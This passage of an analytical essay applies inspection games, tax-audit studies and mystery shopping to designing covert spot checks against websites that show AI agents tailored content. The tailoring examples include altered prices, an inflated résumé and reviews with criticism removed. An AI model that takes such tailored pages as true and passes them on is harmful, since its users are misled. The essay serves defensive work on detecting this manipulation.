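The condition treats *p* as a fixed number, but the checker chooses it and can change it. Suppose all sites are honest. Each check costs money and finds nothing, so the checker stops. Sites can then tailor their content without being caught, so they start doing it. Checks would now catch them, so the checker starts again, and the sites stop. Under any fixed combination of choices, one side would do better by switching.

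The game settles only when each side mixes its choices at a rate that leaves the other indifferent, a state called a mixed equilibrium. The site is indifferent when p × d × F = g, so the checker checks a share g / (d × F) of visits. The checker is indifferent when the cost of a check equals its expected reward, so sites tailor a share k / (d × r) of visits. If a check costs 1 cent and a catch is worth 20 cents to the checker, the checker checks 2% of visits and sites tailor 10% of them.

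If the penalty doubles to $20, the checking rate falls to 1%, but sites still tailor 10% of visits because the penalty doesn't appear in the formula for tailoring.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this argument about police and speeding drivers. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, since the weather doesn't respond. Drivers can't treat the chance of meeting a police car that way, because the police patrol less when fewer people speed. Tsebelis calls the mistake of ignoring the other side's response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone until he found a footprint. He accepts that a heavier fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police then cut their patrols and speeding returns to its old level. In his model, rewards for obeying the law have the same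 temporary effect.

He concludes that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. For spot checks, this means cheaper fetches, better comparisons or a larger reward for catching a violator. In the example, halving the cost of a check would halve tailoring to 5%.

The conclusion holds only if the penalty doesn't affect the inspector's reward. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more attractive and reduces violations. This model would fit a regulator that keeps the fines it imposes. A vendor that tells its agents to avoid a site collects nothing and may lose a source that its users wanted, so Tsebelis's version seems closer to the usual case.

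Other critics have questioned the game itself. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) compared his model with rival models that reached different conclusions. His original result still held when neither side was sure of the other's payoffs and when each had more than two options. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent? (2016)* argues that the payoffs depend on one another, so interpreting the game through mixed strategies is misleading, particularly for tax evasion. Field evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Rauhut and Junker cite some studies that find an effect of punishment on crime and others that don't. Tsebelis took the lack of clear evidence as indirect support for his theory, but this support is weak because crime data are noisy and governments often raise penalties when crime is rising.

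### Laboratory tests of the prediction

In a laboratory, researchers can change the penalty and keep everything else constant. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people in Leipzig play 30 rounds each, for 5,880 decisions. Half of the players could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft earned 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it found a theft. Inspections never missed a theft. The punishment rose from 6 points to 25 in the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 in the second, with half of the rounds played at each level.

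In the mixed equilibrium, inspection should fall from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises, and theft should stay at 50%. The table compares these predictions with the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Equilibrium | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, punishment of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, punishment of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
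| Theft, punishment of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, punishment of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavier, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory requires. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory, so the heavier penalty did deter people, though not completely. At an inspection rate of 31%, a thief facing the heavier punishment lost almost 3 points per theft on average, but at least a third of the players usually stole. A checker who satisfies the deterrence condition should therefore expect some sites to tailor their content to AI agents anyway.

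Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap to limits on how well people calculate. They simulated players whose decisions were partly random, and the results resembled the real ones when chance made up about half of each decision. This is plausible, but they concede that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. A large site that records its earnings automatically might get closer to the equilibrium than people who have played 30 rounds.

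*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment in which inspectors did the reverse of what Tsebelis predicts. It put 675 people into groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty for being caught but not the probability. Another player had chosen that probability from five levels between 25% and 85%, with higher levels costing more. When a participant had set the penalty, the players in charge of detection chose higher probabilities at higher penalties. When a computer drew the penalty at random, their choices showed no such pattern. People took the money less often when the penalty was higher.

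This is weaker evidence against Tsebelis than it looks. His argument is about where behaviour settles after people adjust to each other. Each group played only once, so nobody could learn that checks were finding nothing and cut back. Participants also rarely chose heavy penalties, and only four groups ended up with the heaviest one through those choices.

The more useful finding for spot checks is that the players who could take the money, as a group, guessed about the same probability of detection whatever the penalty was. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties, and another third expected less. So a vendor that announces harsher penalties can't assume site operators will conclude that it is also checking more, and would have to tell them.

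### Announcing the checking rate

The penalty paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to a random inspection rate, meaning that it announces the rate and the sites believe it will keep to it. The idea dates to Michael Maschler's 1966 work, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a short proof for the two-by-two game. The inspector announces the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, and the other side then always obeys the rules. At exactly that rate, the other side is indifferent between obeying and violating, but the inspector can announce a slightly higher rate to make obeying the better choice.

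In the example, the checker publicly commits to pairing slightly more than 2% of visits, and tailoring stops. The checks cost it about 0.02 cents per visit. Without commitment, sites tailor 10% of visits, and if each tailored page does 15 cents of harm, the checker loses 1.5 cents per visit, or 75 times as much. With commitment, a larger penalty also helps, because doubling it halves the rate that the checker must announce, and sites still remain honest.

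Tsebelis thought his result would hold even if the police moved first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, people would stop speeding, and the police would then want to patrol less. This is right if the police can go back on their choice. The two results differ only because von Stengel's inspector can't.

Once the announcement works, a web checker would be tempted to quietly stop checking, because every check costs money and finds nothing. Sites that suspected this would start tailoring their content again. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a textbook chapter on deterrence, therefore requires the announcement to be credible, and von Stengel has the inspector use a roulette wheel or a similar device whose probability the other side can verify.

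It is hard to verify the rate of checks that nobody is supposed to notice. If a vendor tried to show its rate by publishing a list of its checks a few weeks later, site operators could look up the times in their logs, find the undeclared requests and learn what the disguise looks like. Showing the list only to an outside auditor would avoid this, provided operators trusted the auditor.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires someone to monitor offenders but sees only how many the monitor detects. The same number can come from heavy monitoring with few offenders or light monitoring with many, so the authority can get only the lightest monitoring that could produce that number. In the model, raising the punishment can even reduce deterrence. A regulator that asked vendors to check sites would face the same problem if it judged them by the number of sites they caught.

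### What secrecy is worth

A commitment to random checks doesn't by itself require that the checks be secret. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspections that the other side can observe, such as visits to a plant, from those it can't, such as remote surveillance. A violator who can see inspections can time the violation around them. Von Stengel's first theorem can be used to calculate how much this helps the violator.

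Suppose there are ten periods, the inspector can inspect in two of them, and the violator wants to violate once. The violator doesn't know whether an inspection is coming in the current period but sees each one after it has happened. If he violates undetected, he gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If an inspection coincides with the violation, he loses *b*, the penalty factor, and the inspector gains *b*. Let *b* be 1 to begin with.

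The theorem uses a sum, s(n, m), for *n* periods and *m* inspections, which adds up the binomial coefficients "n choose i" multiplied by b^(m − i), for *i* from 0 to *m*. With b = 1, ten periods and two inspections give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability s(9, 1) / s(10, 2), which is (1 + 9)/56, or about 18%. If the violator strikes at once, he escapes 46 times in 56 and incurs the penalty 10 times, so his average payoff is 36/56, or 0.643. Waiting does not raise his average, because the inspector adjusts the probability in each later period. The game is therefore worth −0.643 to the inspector.

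If the violator can't see the inspections, the inspector can pick two of the ten periods at random, and any violation then has a 20% chance of meeting an inspection. The inspector's average payoff is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. This figure isn't in von Stengel's paper, but neither side can improve on it. Secrecy raises the inspector's average by 0.043, about 7% of what the violator would have gained without it.

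The benefit of disguising the checks seems small here, but it grows with the penalty, as the violator's average gain at larger penalty factors shows.

| Penalty factor | Violator sees past inspections | Violator sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0 |

When the violator can't see inspections, a penalty factor above 4 gives violation a negative expected payoff, so he doesn't violate. This agrees with the deterrence condition, since the checking rate is 20%, a check never fails, and a violator who is penalized 4 and forgoes a gain of 1 loses *F* = 5 in total. When he can see past inspections, no finite penalty deters him completely, because he can wait until the inspector has used both inspections and then violate safely. The inspector could save them for the end, but that would leave the early periods unchecked.

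Commitment doesn't solve this problem. Von Stengel finds that when the inspector announces his inspection probabilities, the other side behaves legally while inspections remain and violates once they run out. With a penalty factor of 1, the chance that inspections run out before the tenth period is again 36/56.

The weakness comes from fixing the number of inspections, which a web checker need not do. If it decides separately on each visit whether to check, with a 20% chance every time, past checks reveal nothing about the next one, and a factor above 4 deters even a site that has noticed all of them. The checker's bill will then vary from month to month. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties set an agreed frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. A checker should therefore announce a rate per visit, not a monthly quota. It still has to keep the site from recognising a check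 when it arrives.

A site that could tailor every visit may want to commit more than one violation. Von Stengel's formula covers this case too, and the inspector's best probabilities stay the same however many violations are planned, provided that the penalty is proportional to the gain. The inspector also doesn't need to know what happened in the periods without inspections, which suits the web, where the checker never learns what a site did on the visits it didn't check.

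### Hiding without comparing

Agents could also hide their identity on some real visits without comparing pages. If a vendor's agents hide on 20% of visits, the site can tailor only the other 80%, and its average gain per visit falls from 10 cents to 8. Users get untailored pages a fifth of the time. The vendor makes no extra requests, and because it accuses nobody, there are no false alarms.

But the site still profits from tailoring, because each declared visit earns it as much as before and it loses nothing on the hidden ones. It would stop only if the remaining gain no longer covered the cost of setting up and maintaining the tailored pages, and King's short script suggests that this cost may be very small. To remove the gain, agents would have to hide on every visit, with the drawbacks that Meunier and Major describe. In the example, checking 2% of visits deters the site more than hiding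 on 50% of them.

The comparison reverses when nobody can impose a penalty. If *F* is zero, spot checks deter no one, but hiding still protects users in proportion to the share of visits it covers. This could matter for sites that appear briefly, earn what they can and disappear.

A vendor could run spot checks using visits its agents already make for users. Agents visit popular pages many times an hour, so an undeclared visit for one user and a declared visit for another may happen close together, and the vendor could compare the two copies without making an extra request. The undeclared visit would also behave like a customer's, because the agent would be doing a real task. However, the vendor would need permission to reuse pages it had opened for its users, and pages that change for each visitor wouldn't match.

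### How well the game fits the web

The model has one inspector, but several vendors would check the same site. Suppose two vendors each bring half of the site's agent traffic, and each can cost the site only $5 by sending its agents elsewhere. Each would then have to check 4% of its agents' visits, instead of the 2% that is enough with a $10 penalty. If they shared their findings and both acted on them, 2% would be enough again. Neither vendor could safely leave the checking to the other, because the site can tell whose agent is visiting and could tailor pages only for the vendor that never checks.

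A single checker also has many sites to cover. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two inspectees. The inspector should concentrate on one inspectee, chosen at random, if the chance of detection grows faster than the effort spent, and divide the effort between both if it grows more slowly. Paired fetches probably fit the first case at low effort, since a single pair seldom justifies an accusation. That favours checking a few randomly chosen sites thoroughly over checking every site once.

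The model also assumes that the checker knows *g*, which in practice it can only guess. A 2% check rate with a $10 penalty deters sites that earn less than 10 cents per tailored visit, but a site that earns 50 cents would continue until the rate exceeded 10%. The checker could look more often where it expects large gains. A regulator could instead set fines as a multiple of the gain, as in von Stengel's model, so that a single rate would deter every site. It would then have to estimate the gain after catching the site. Vendors can't scale their penalty this way, because what a site loses when agents avoid it depends on how much business those agents brought.

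Sites have to know roughly how likely a check is. In the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, 28% to 42% of guesses, depending on the version, matched the probability the enforcer had chosen. Picking at random from the five levels would have been right 20% of the time.

Finally, the game assumes that a site weighs the chance of being caught, but many operators may copy what seems to work for others. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a population whose members switch to whatever strategy appears more successful. Such operators respond to the penalties they see. With a 1% chance of being caught per tailored visit, a site with a thousand agent visits a day would almost certainly be caught within a day. A site with ten visits a month has a 90% chance of getting through any given month, and other operators could watch it profit for most of a year. Publicising each penalty would help deter operators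 who imitate, but it would do less to deter a site whose software tests different pages and keeps whichever earns the most, because the software has only gains to learn from until the site is first penalised.

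## What tax audits show about rates and fines

Tax authorities have much the same problem as a web checker, because they can examine only a small share of returns and need people to file the rest honestly. Since 1972, economists have had a formal theory of how taxpayers respond, and several governments have since tested parts of it on thousands of taxpayers.

### The taxpayer's gamble

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, treated a tax return as a bet. A taxpayer knows his income and the tax office doesn't. He saves the tax on any income he leaves out, unless he is audited, in which case he pays that tax and a fine. He knows the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, and he declares whatever amount suits him best on average, giving extra weight to losses if he dislikes risk.

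In the simplest version, the fine is a multiple *s* of the unpaid tax. Each pound he evades saves him a pound, but with probability *p* he has to hand it back and pay *s* pounds on top. Evasion pays on average whenever

p × (1 + s) < 1.

This is the reverse of the deterrence condition from the inspection game, with audits that always detect evasion and a penalty *F* equal to the tax plus the fine.

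*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) gives British figures for people who file their own returns, such as landlords and the self-employed. Between 1999 and 2009, their average chance of an audit was about 2.84% a year, and the maximum penalty was 100% of the tax due, on top of the tax itself. An audit would cost someone who evaded £1,000 at most £2,000, so they would lose at most £57 on average and come out at least £943 ahead. To make evasion unprofitable, the tax office would have to audit more than half of all returns or raise the fine to more than 34 times the unpaid tax.

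Dislike of risk doesn't close the gap. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor (logarithmic utility). Under that assumption, the model predicts that a man who earns £40,000 and owes £8,000 in tax would evade all £8,000. For it to predict that he would evade only a third, he would have to be so cautious that he would refuse a coin toss that might lose him 5% of his income, however large the prize for winning.

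Taxpayers are much more honest than predicted. Auditors who examined about 35,000 randomly selected British returns found that 36% underpaid, by an average of £2,314, or about 32% of the average tax bill. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimate that people underreported 16.7% of the individual income tax they owed between 2014 and 2016. Auditors miss some evasion, so the true British figures are probably higher, but auditors would have to miss most of it for the prediction to be right.

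Conscience may explain part of the difference. But the model also leaves out three things that matter for spot checks: how tax offices learn about income without an audit, what taxpayers believe about audits, and what happens to people after an auditor catches them.

### Income that other people report

Employees can hardly hide wages that their employers report to the tax office. The office can compare the employer's report with the employee's by computer, so an employee who declares too little will probably hear about it even without an audit. For wages, the relevant probability of detection is therefore close to 100%, not 2.84%.

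The best evidence comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. Auditors thoroughly examined the 2007 returns of a randomly chosen half, without warning, and left the other half alone. Because the audits were random, the results describe taxpayers in general, not just those who looked suspicious.

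*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that people evaded between 0.2% and 0.9% of the income that somebody else also reported, and about 37% of the income that only they reported. Self-reported income was only about 5% of the total, but it accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors found. These figures imply that Danes hid about 2% of all income. General honesty can't fully explain this low rate, because Danes had good opportunities to hide a small part of their income and often did so.

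Advani and colleagues compare the British and Danish results by type of income.

| | Denmark | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment income that people failed to report | 14.9% | 26.1% |
| Dividend income that people failed to report | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Employment income that people failed to report | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Recipients who misreported self-employment income | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Recipients who misreported dividends | 2.2% | 10.5% |
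| Recipients who misreported employment income | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The Danish figure for self-employment is lower than 37%, presumably because other people report some of that income too. The British figures leave out most ordinary employees, so they probably overstate the difference between the countries.

In Britain, third-party reports of income predicted how much people hid but not whether they hid any. More than a quarter of people with employment income underreported it, but only by a little. Third-party reports thus seem to reduce how much people hide more than they stop people from hiding income, at least among those with complicated tax affairs.

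For a web checker, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is a record that the site doesn't control or can't easily change for agents alone. A hotel's price reaches booking companies and appears on customers' bills. If a site quotes an agent one price and charges its user another, the vendor could learn this from the receipt without a second fetch. A job candidate's titles can be checked with former employers, which would have exposed the inflated résumé in the SPLX test. This would not work for flattering adjectives or for a review shown to agents with its criticism removed, because no third party reports on those.

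So the checker should use its paired fetches where other records are missing. In Denmark, auditing only self-reported income would have covered a twentieth of all income and found most of the evasion. Evasion per krone was more than 100 times as high in self-reported income as in other income.

### Letters that threaten an audit

Reports from third parties raise the actual chance of detection. Researchers have tested the effect of changing the chance taxpayers expect by writing to them before they file.

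In 1995 Minnesota tested several ways of improving tax compliance, including better services and a new form, on about 47,000 randomly selected taxpayers (Coleman, *The Minnesota income tax compliance experiment*, 1996). The state sent 1,724 people a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) compares them with a control group that got no such letter.

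Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter increased their tax payments from the previous year by more than the control group did. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. Among those who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay tax in instalments during the year, the difference was not statistically significant. This agrees with the Danish results, since a threat can't raise payments much among people who evade little.

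High earners' reported tax, by contrast, fell sharply compared with the control group's. An earlier version of the paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), suggests that a tax audit is a negotiation. A wealthy taxpayer who has a good accountant and expects to be audited anyway may therefore treat his return as an opening offer and start low. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the surprising result, and the experiment didn't test it. High earners' incomes also vary a lot from year to year, which makes results from a small group of them hard to interpret.

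If the explanation is right, a large publisher or retailer that expects a vendor to review its agent pages by hand might make them more favourable to itself, so that it has something to concede. A small shop lacks that bargaining power and would be more likely to behave like the middle-income taxpayers.

The Danish trial also used letters. In 2008 the researchers randomly divided each half of their sample and told people that the chance of an audit of their next return was zero, 50% or 100%. The threats led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that others reported, which again suggests that the effect depends on how easily people can hide income.

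The letters show that an announcement can change behaviour before anyone checks. However, the letters in both experiments threatened far more scrutiny than a web checker is likely to apply. Neither experiment shows whether an operator would notice an announced rise in the checking rate from 2% to 4%.

### What an audit changes afterwards

An audit can deter people who are never audited, which tax researchers call general deterrence, or change how the audited person files later, which they call specific deterrence. The Allingham–Sandmo model predicts no specific deterrence. It assumes that taxpayers already know the audit rate and the fine, so, as Beer and colleagues point out, they learn nothing from being audited.

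Audits often affect how people report their tax for years afterwards. Advani and colleagues studied a programme in which the British tax authority selected more than 53,000 returns at random over eleven years. They compared each audited taxpayer with six similar taxpayers whom the authority could have selected but didn't. The audited taxpayers reported more tax than the others for at least five years, with the largest increase two years after the audited return. By the eighth year the difference had almost disappeared. Over the first five years the extra tax came to £1,230 per audit, about 1.5 times the £826 that the average audit recovered directly. They cite a study of random American audits that found almost the same ratio. The published version (2023) attributes 60–65% of all revenue from audits to the change in later reporting.

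Audits had a measurable effect only on people whose returns contained errors, and those people changed their behaviour whether or not they received a penalty. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, a study of random audits in Norway, similarly found that people caught making errors complied better for six years even though nobody fined them.

Advani and colleagues tested three explanations for this effect. If people learned from an audit that fines were heavier than they thought, the effect should be permanent. If they came to expect more audits, it should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. If the audit gave the tax office useful information, the effect should last longest where income is stable, because last year's figure then makes underreporting easy to spot. For pension income, which hardly changes, 80% of the effect remained after six years,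 while the effect on self-employment income and dividends was close to zero after three. The estimates for single types of income are imprecise, so the researchers also compared different types within the same person. The effect lasted longer for the steadier type in eight of ten comparisons, a result that chance would produce about 5.5% of the time.

The information explanation therefore has decent support, but it can't be the only one, because the Danish and Minnesotan letters changed behaviour without giving the tax office any information. The explanation suggests that a web checker should keep the copies from past checks. A hotel's star rating or a candidate's degree should be the same next month, so a stored human copy can expose a false claim without another undeclared fetch. A room price goes out of date within hours, so the checker has to fetch it again each time.

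In laboratory experiments, players often declare less just after an audit, as if another were unlikely to follow so soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in craters because they thought a second shell wouldn't land in the same place. Advani and colleagues found no sign of it among real taxpayers. Beer and colleagues found a similar effect in one group, and the type of audit made a large difference.

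The study covered about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Just over 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 returns, and almost 14,000 had an audit by post. The table shows how much more tax the audited people later reported than similar people who were not audited. An audit is classed as early if it began before the person filed the next year's return, and late if it began after.

| Type of audit | Early | Late |
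|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face, first two years | +42% | +21% |
| By post, first year | −3% | no effect expected |
| By post, second year | −6% | +26% |

The late postal audits began after taxpayers had filed their next return, so they could affect only the one after that. The IRS chose these taxpayers because they looked risky, so the comparison relies on statistical matching on more than 200 variables and is weaker evidence than a random trial. The researchers can't explain why early postal audits backfired, and differences in the issues the letters raised don't account for it.

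In one survey, most people who had been through a face-to-face audit said so when asked, but most of those audited by post said that nobody had audited them. About 40% of people who are sent audit letters never answer them. Postal audits cost the IRS $564 each, against $6,418 for a face-to-face audit, and made up around 85% of its audits in 2023. The actual audit rate can therefore rise while the perceived rate stays the same.

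An undeclared fetch is even less noticeable than a letter. If it works as intended, only dishonest operators learn about it, and only when they are penalized. Operators therefore can't accurately judge the checking rate from the checks themselves, which is another reason for the checker to announce the rate.

### Heavier inspection for past offenders

The compliance puzzle also appears in environmental regulation. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and a firm it does pursue can expect a penalty smaller than the cost of obeying, yet firms still often obey.

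Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, explained how this could happen when the law caps fines. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more often than the other. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the heavily inspected group and can leave only by passing an inspection there. Firms in that group therefore have two reasons to obey: to avoid the fine and to get a chance to leave.

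Suppose, using invented numbers, that tailoring earns a site 10 cents a visit, the most a checker can take from the site is 40 cents, and every check of a tailored visit detects the tailoring. If the checker treats all sites alike, it must check more than 25% of visits to deter tailoring. If it checks only 9%, a tailored visit costs the site 3.6 cents on average, less than the 10 cents it earns, so every site tailors.

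The checker can also divide sites into those in good standing and those on a watch list. It checks 2% of visits to sites in good standing and doesn't penalise a first offence, but it moves the offender to the watch list. It checks 16% of visits to listed sites and fines them the full 40 cents for every tailored page it finds. A listed site that passes a check has a one in eight chance of returning to good standing.

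A site on the list that keeps tailoring earns 10 − 0.16 × 40 = 3.6 cents a visit and never leaves the list. If it stops tailoring, it earns nothing for an average of 50 visits, then returns to good standing and can tailor for another 50 on average before the checker catches it again. This averages 5 cents a visit over time, so stopping while on the list is the better plan. The site is then honest half the time, and the checker checks an average of 9% of visits, the same rate that achieved nothing before. Using the same budget to check just over 25% of visits to a fixed 36% of sites would make only those sites honest.

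In this example, sites tailor their content only when a first offence goes unpenalised, so the checker never collects a penalty. An observer would see an inspector overlook every violation it finds, which is close to what puzzled people about the American agency.

Under this arrangement, every site in good standing tailors its pages, so half of all visits still produce a tailored page. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them. In the example, a site that earns 20 cents a visit would make 13.6 cents by tailoring while on the list and only 10 by moving on and off it, so it would always tailor. A site that earns 2 cents would have been honest all the time under uniform checks at 9%, but now it tailors half the time. A checker that can't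 tell these sites apart may do worse with two groups than with one.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory. Participants moved between the two groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. The researchers attributed this to limits on how well people calculate. Rauhut and Junker gave the same reason for their theft experiment, so a checker probably shouldn't expect operators to respond precisely to either scheme.

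*Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. A vendor could do the same by ignoring a publisher's trimmed Markdown pages as long as its prices and product claims match. This would also help the checker avoid many arguments over harmless differences.

British practice combines targeting with a small random sample. The tax authority aims most audits at returns that look risky, at about 70 times the rate of its random ones. Targeting makes sense because 4% of the people who underpaid owed more than 42% of the missing money. But the random audits give everyone some chance of being examined, and they supply the statistics the authority uses to identify risky returns. The authority doesn't tell people which kind of audit they face.

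A web checker needs random sampling more than a tax office does, because it starts with no record of which sites tailor their content to AI agents. It may struggle to maintain its rate of checks, though. About a third of the British tax audits selected at random never took place, mostly because local teams were short of staff.

### Where websites differ from taxpayers

Harrington's watch list works only if an offender can't leave it by changing his name. Taxpayers can't easily do that because the tax office gives each of them a permanent reference number. A website needs only a domain name, which anyone can register in minutes, often without revealing who they are. A fraudulent shop on the list would reopen at a new address that wasn't on it. The checker could put every new site on the list, but this would burden honest newcomers and require checking far more sites. The list would therefore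 work mainly on established sites, which would lose too much by starting again under a new name.

A tax office also deals with a limited population. About 9 million people filed their own returns in Britain during the years Advani and colleagues studied, and the authority sent each of them a notice to do so. Nobody has a list of the websites an agent might visit, and site operators don't file anything. The checker learns about a site only when an agent goes there, so it can't calculate a risk score for each site in advance, as the IRS does.

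Tax offices have legal powers that a checker lacks. They can demand bank records, question the taxpayer and fine him, because he lives or earns money in their country. A site's operator may be in a country whose regulator has no interest in what an American company's agent saw. A taxpayer also can't alter a filed return after the auditor writes to him, while a web page can change between one request and the next.

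The cheapest American audit costs hundreds of dollars and takes up the taxpayer's time, while a paired fetch costs the checker very little and the site almost nothing. A vendor could easily check 5% or 10% of its agents' visits, which no tax office could do with returns. A taxpayer who cheats also risks being caught on one return a year, whereas a busy site that tailors every page takes that risk on every visit from an agent, so it would be checked much sooner.

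## What mystery shopping and unannounced inspections show

In mystery shopping, an organisation trains people to pose as customers, gives each one a story and a list of questions, and has them record how the staff treated them. This is closer to an undeclared fetch than a tax audit is, because a bank clerk serving a mystery shopper thinks she has an ordinary customer, while a taxpayer usually knows about an audit.

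### How regulators pose as customers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, used mystery shopping to test access to basic bank accounts. These accounts have no fees or overdraft, and the nine largest providers must offer them to people who can't get an ordinary account. According to the FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026), shoppers made 272 branch visits and 26 phone calls. Each shopper played one of two characters who needed an account to receive money to live on. One was short of money and had no fixed address, passport or driving licence. The other was going through bankruptcy but had standard identification.

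The shoppers described their circumstances and waited to see whether staff would bring up a basic account. If staff didn't, the shopper asked pre-agreed questions that should have prompted it. The FCA judged each conversation on four points, including whether staff had recognised that the customer was eligible, and rated 28% of the conversations good or very good, 38% fair and 34% poor or very poor. In 29%, staff mentioned basic accounts only after the prompt. In about 15%, staff didn't mention them even then, and staff told one shopper that the accounts probably no longer existed.

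The FCA would not have learned this from complaints, because a customer who has never heard of basic accounts can't complain that nobody offered her one. The user of an AI agent is in the same position when a site shows the agent a tailored page.

The exercise was too small to measure any one bank's performance precisely. If the FCA divided the 298 conversations evenly, each bank had about 33. A bank that did badly in ten of them would have an observed failure rate of 30%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The FCA published only combined results, gave each bank private feedback and asked all nine for a plan to improve.

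Covert tests can also lead to penalties. In 2012 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), sent shoppers to six large banks to ask for investment advice. CNN (2013) reports that the advice was unsuitable in 11% of 231 cases, and that in another 15% the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to judge whether the product was appropriate. The regulator later fined Santander over its investment advice, and European CEO's *Santander fined £12.4m after poor advice ‘lets its customers down badly’* connects the fine to the exercise.

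### Paired testing

A checker needs two shoppers to learn whether a business treats two kinds of customer differently. Fair-housing groups and government researchers in the United States have used this method, called paired testing, for decades to find landlords and letting agents who discriminate. Two testers, say one black and one white, claim the same income, job and family and ask about the same flat shortly after one another. Each separately records which flats the agent mentioned, what rent he quoted and whether he offered a viewing. If the agent tells the black tester that the flat has gone, she has no reason to doubt him until somebody compares her notes with the white tester's.

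Paired testing for housing discrimination is the closest human counterpart of a paired fetch, and it shares the main difficulty that treatment can differ for innocent reasons. Somebody may have rented the flat between the two visits, or the second tester may have met a more helpful colleague. To allow for this, researchers can vary who goes first and count differences in both directions. Suppose that in 1,000 tests the white tester hears about more flats in 300 and the black tester in 180 (the numbers are invented). The gap of 120, or 12% of tests, is a better estimate of systematic discrimination than 30%, because chance also produces differences and should favour each tester about equally often.

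A web checker could apply this to prices. If a hotel changes its price every hour, the declared copy should show the higher price about as often as the undeclared one. If the declared copy shows the higher price in 300 of 1,000 pairs and the lower price in 180, the hourly changes almost certainly can't explain the gap, as long as the checker randomised which fetch went first. The checker doesn't have to decide which of the 300 pairs were innocent. The method doesn't account for innocent differences that always run the same way, such as a Markdown copy that is always shorter than the page.

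Two human testers always differ in more than the trait being studied. They may have different accents or levels of confidence, and testers who know the purpose of the study may expect bad treatment and see it where there was none. Programs are much easier to match, but a declared and an undeclared fetch usually still differ in several ways, including the signature, the User-Agent string and the IP address. If the two addresses are in different countries, a shop that sets prices by country will seem to be tailoring them for agents. The checker should therefore use IP addresses in the same country and, when it finds a difference, repeat the declared fetch with one signal removed at a time to see which signals the site responds to.

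### Whether covert testing improves behaviour

Covert testing plainly finds misconduct, but there is much less evidence on whether businesses behave better because they know it happens. The ideal experiment would tell a random half of businesses that covert testers were coming and then compare the two halves. None of the studies below did this.

The British banks offer a rough before-and-after comparison. The FCA's *Retail banking* (2020) describes an earlier mystery-shopping exercise on basic accounts at five of the nine providers. Staff often failed to recognise eligible customers, told them little or nothing about the accounts and asked for proof of identity that the rules didn't require. The FCA published these findings, encouraged all providers to act on them and said that basic accounts would remain a key focus. Six years later its shoppers found much the same failings. The 2020 review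 gives no percentages, so the banks may have improved somewhat. But neither review names a bank or announces a fine, and covert tests without a penalty are unlikely to deter much.

Tobacco shops in the United States face covert tests that do carry a penalty. Since the 1990s, federal law has required states to inspect shops at random and without warning, and inspectors send in teenagers who try to buy cigarettes. The share of shops that sold to them fell substantially over the following years. However, cigarette prices, state laws and attitudes to smoking were changing too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the tests caused.

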